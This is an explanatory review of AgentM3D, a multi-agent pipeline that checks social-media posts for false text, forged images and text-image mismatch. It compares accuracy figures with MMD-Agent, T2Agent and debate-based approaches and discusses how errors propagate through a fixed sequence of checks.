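*Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentM3D, a system that divides the work between agents without having them debate. It checks, in order, whether the text is false, whether the image is forged or implausible, and whether the text and image belong together. It stops at the first problem it finds, which becomes the label, and a post that passes all three checks counts as real.

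For difficult posts, each agent writes five answers with reasons, and a separate model scores them. For the text and image checks, a critic adds a second score, using tools that look for faulty logic or forgery. The system keeps the answer with the highest total. A planning agent decides which posts count as difficult, and it selected 69% of the posts in MMFakeBench.

The tests used 1,000 posts from MMFakeBench and 900 from a mixture of three other collections. Every method had to choose among four labels, and all used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy is in percent:

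| Method | MMFakeBench | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 46.9 | 33.6 |
| One prompt, best of five answers | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| T2Agent, tree search over tools | 54.3 | 36.2 |
| MMD-Agent, three checks in sequence | 59.4 | 43.3 |
| MMD-Agent, best of five answers | 60.1 | 42.3 |
| AgentM3D | 62.0 | 48.1 |

MMD-Agent, an older system that makes the same three checks, had already achieved most of AgentM3D's improvement over a single prompt. It beat the single prompt by 12.5 points on MMFakeBench and 9.7 on the mixture, and AgentM3D added another 2.6 and 4.8. Choosing the best of five answers to one prompt did not help, so extra attempts do not explain the improvement. A majority vote over those answers might have done better, but the paper does not include one.

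So asking separately about the text, the image and their relation can produce a large gain without any debate. Part of that gain may be specific to tests with four labels. The single prompt's F1 on MMFakeBench was only 37.0%, well below its accuracy, which suggests that the model rarely assigned some of the labels. Separate questions make it check for each one. The gain could be smaller on tests where the only labels are "misleading" and "genuine".

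These results make the missing comparisons in the debate papers more important. MV-Debate's contraster, MM-StanceDet's conflict agent and AgentM3D's last check all look for the same thing in a post, but only the contraster also takes part in a debate. AgentM3D was not tested against any debate system, and its 62.0% cannot be compared with the 0.82 of Sagar and colleagues, who used different posts and could search more widely. T2Agent, whose tree search inspired the one Sagar and colleagues used, did worse here than three simple checks run in sequence.

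When Jiang and colleagues added a critic to the check on whether text and image belong together, accuracy fell slightly. They suspect the critic added noise, because the model that scores the answers already checked whether the reasoning supported the label.

In a fixed sequence of checks, an early error can end the process before image and text are compared, which debate could in principle fix. If the text check and the image check each wrongly flag 10% of out-of-context posts, and their errors are independent, only 81% of those posts reach the check that could identify the mismatch. The rest are still classified as misinformation, but with the wrong explanation, and if a genuine post fails the first check, no later step can correct the error. In a debate, an agent that had compared the photograph with the caption could challenge such an early verdict. To save computation, a design could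 reopen only the cases in which the three checks disagree, but it would still have to run all three on every post.
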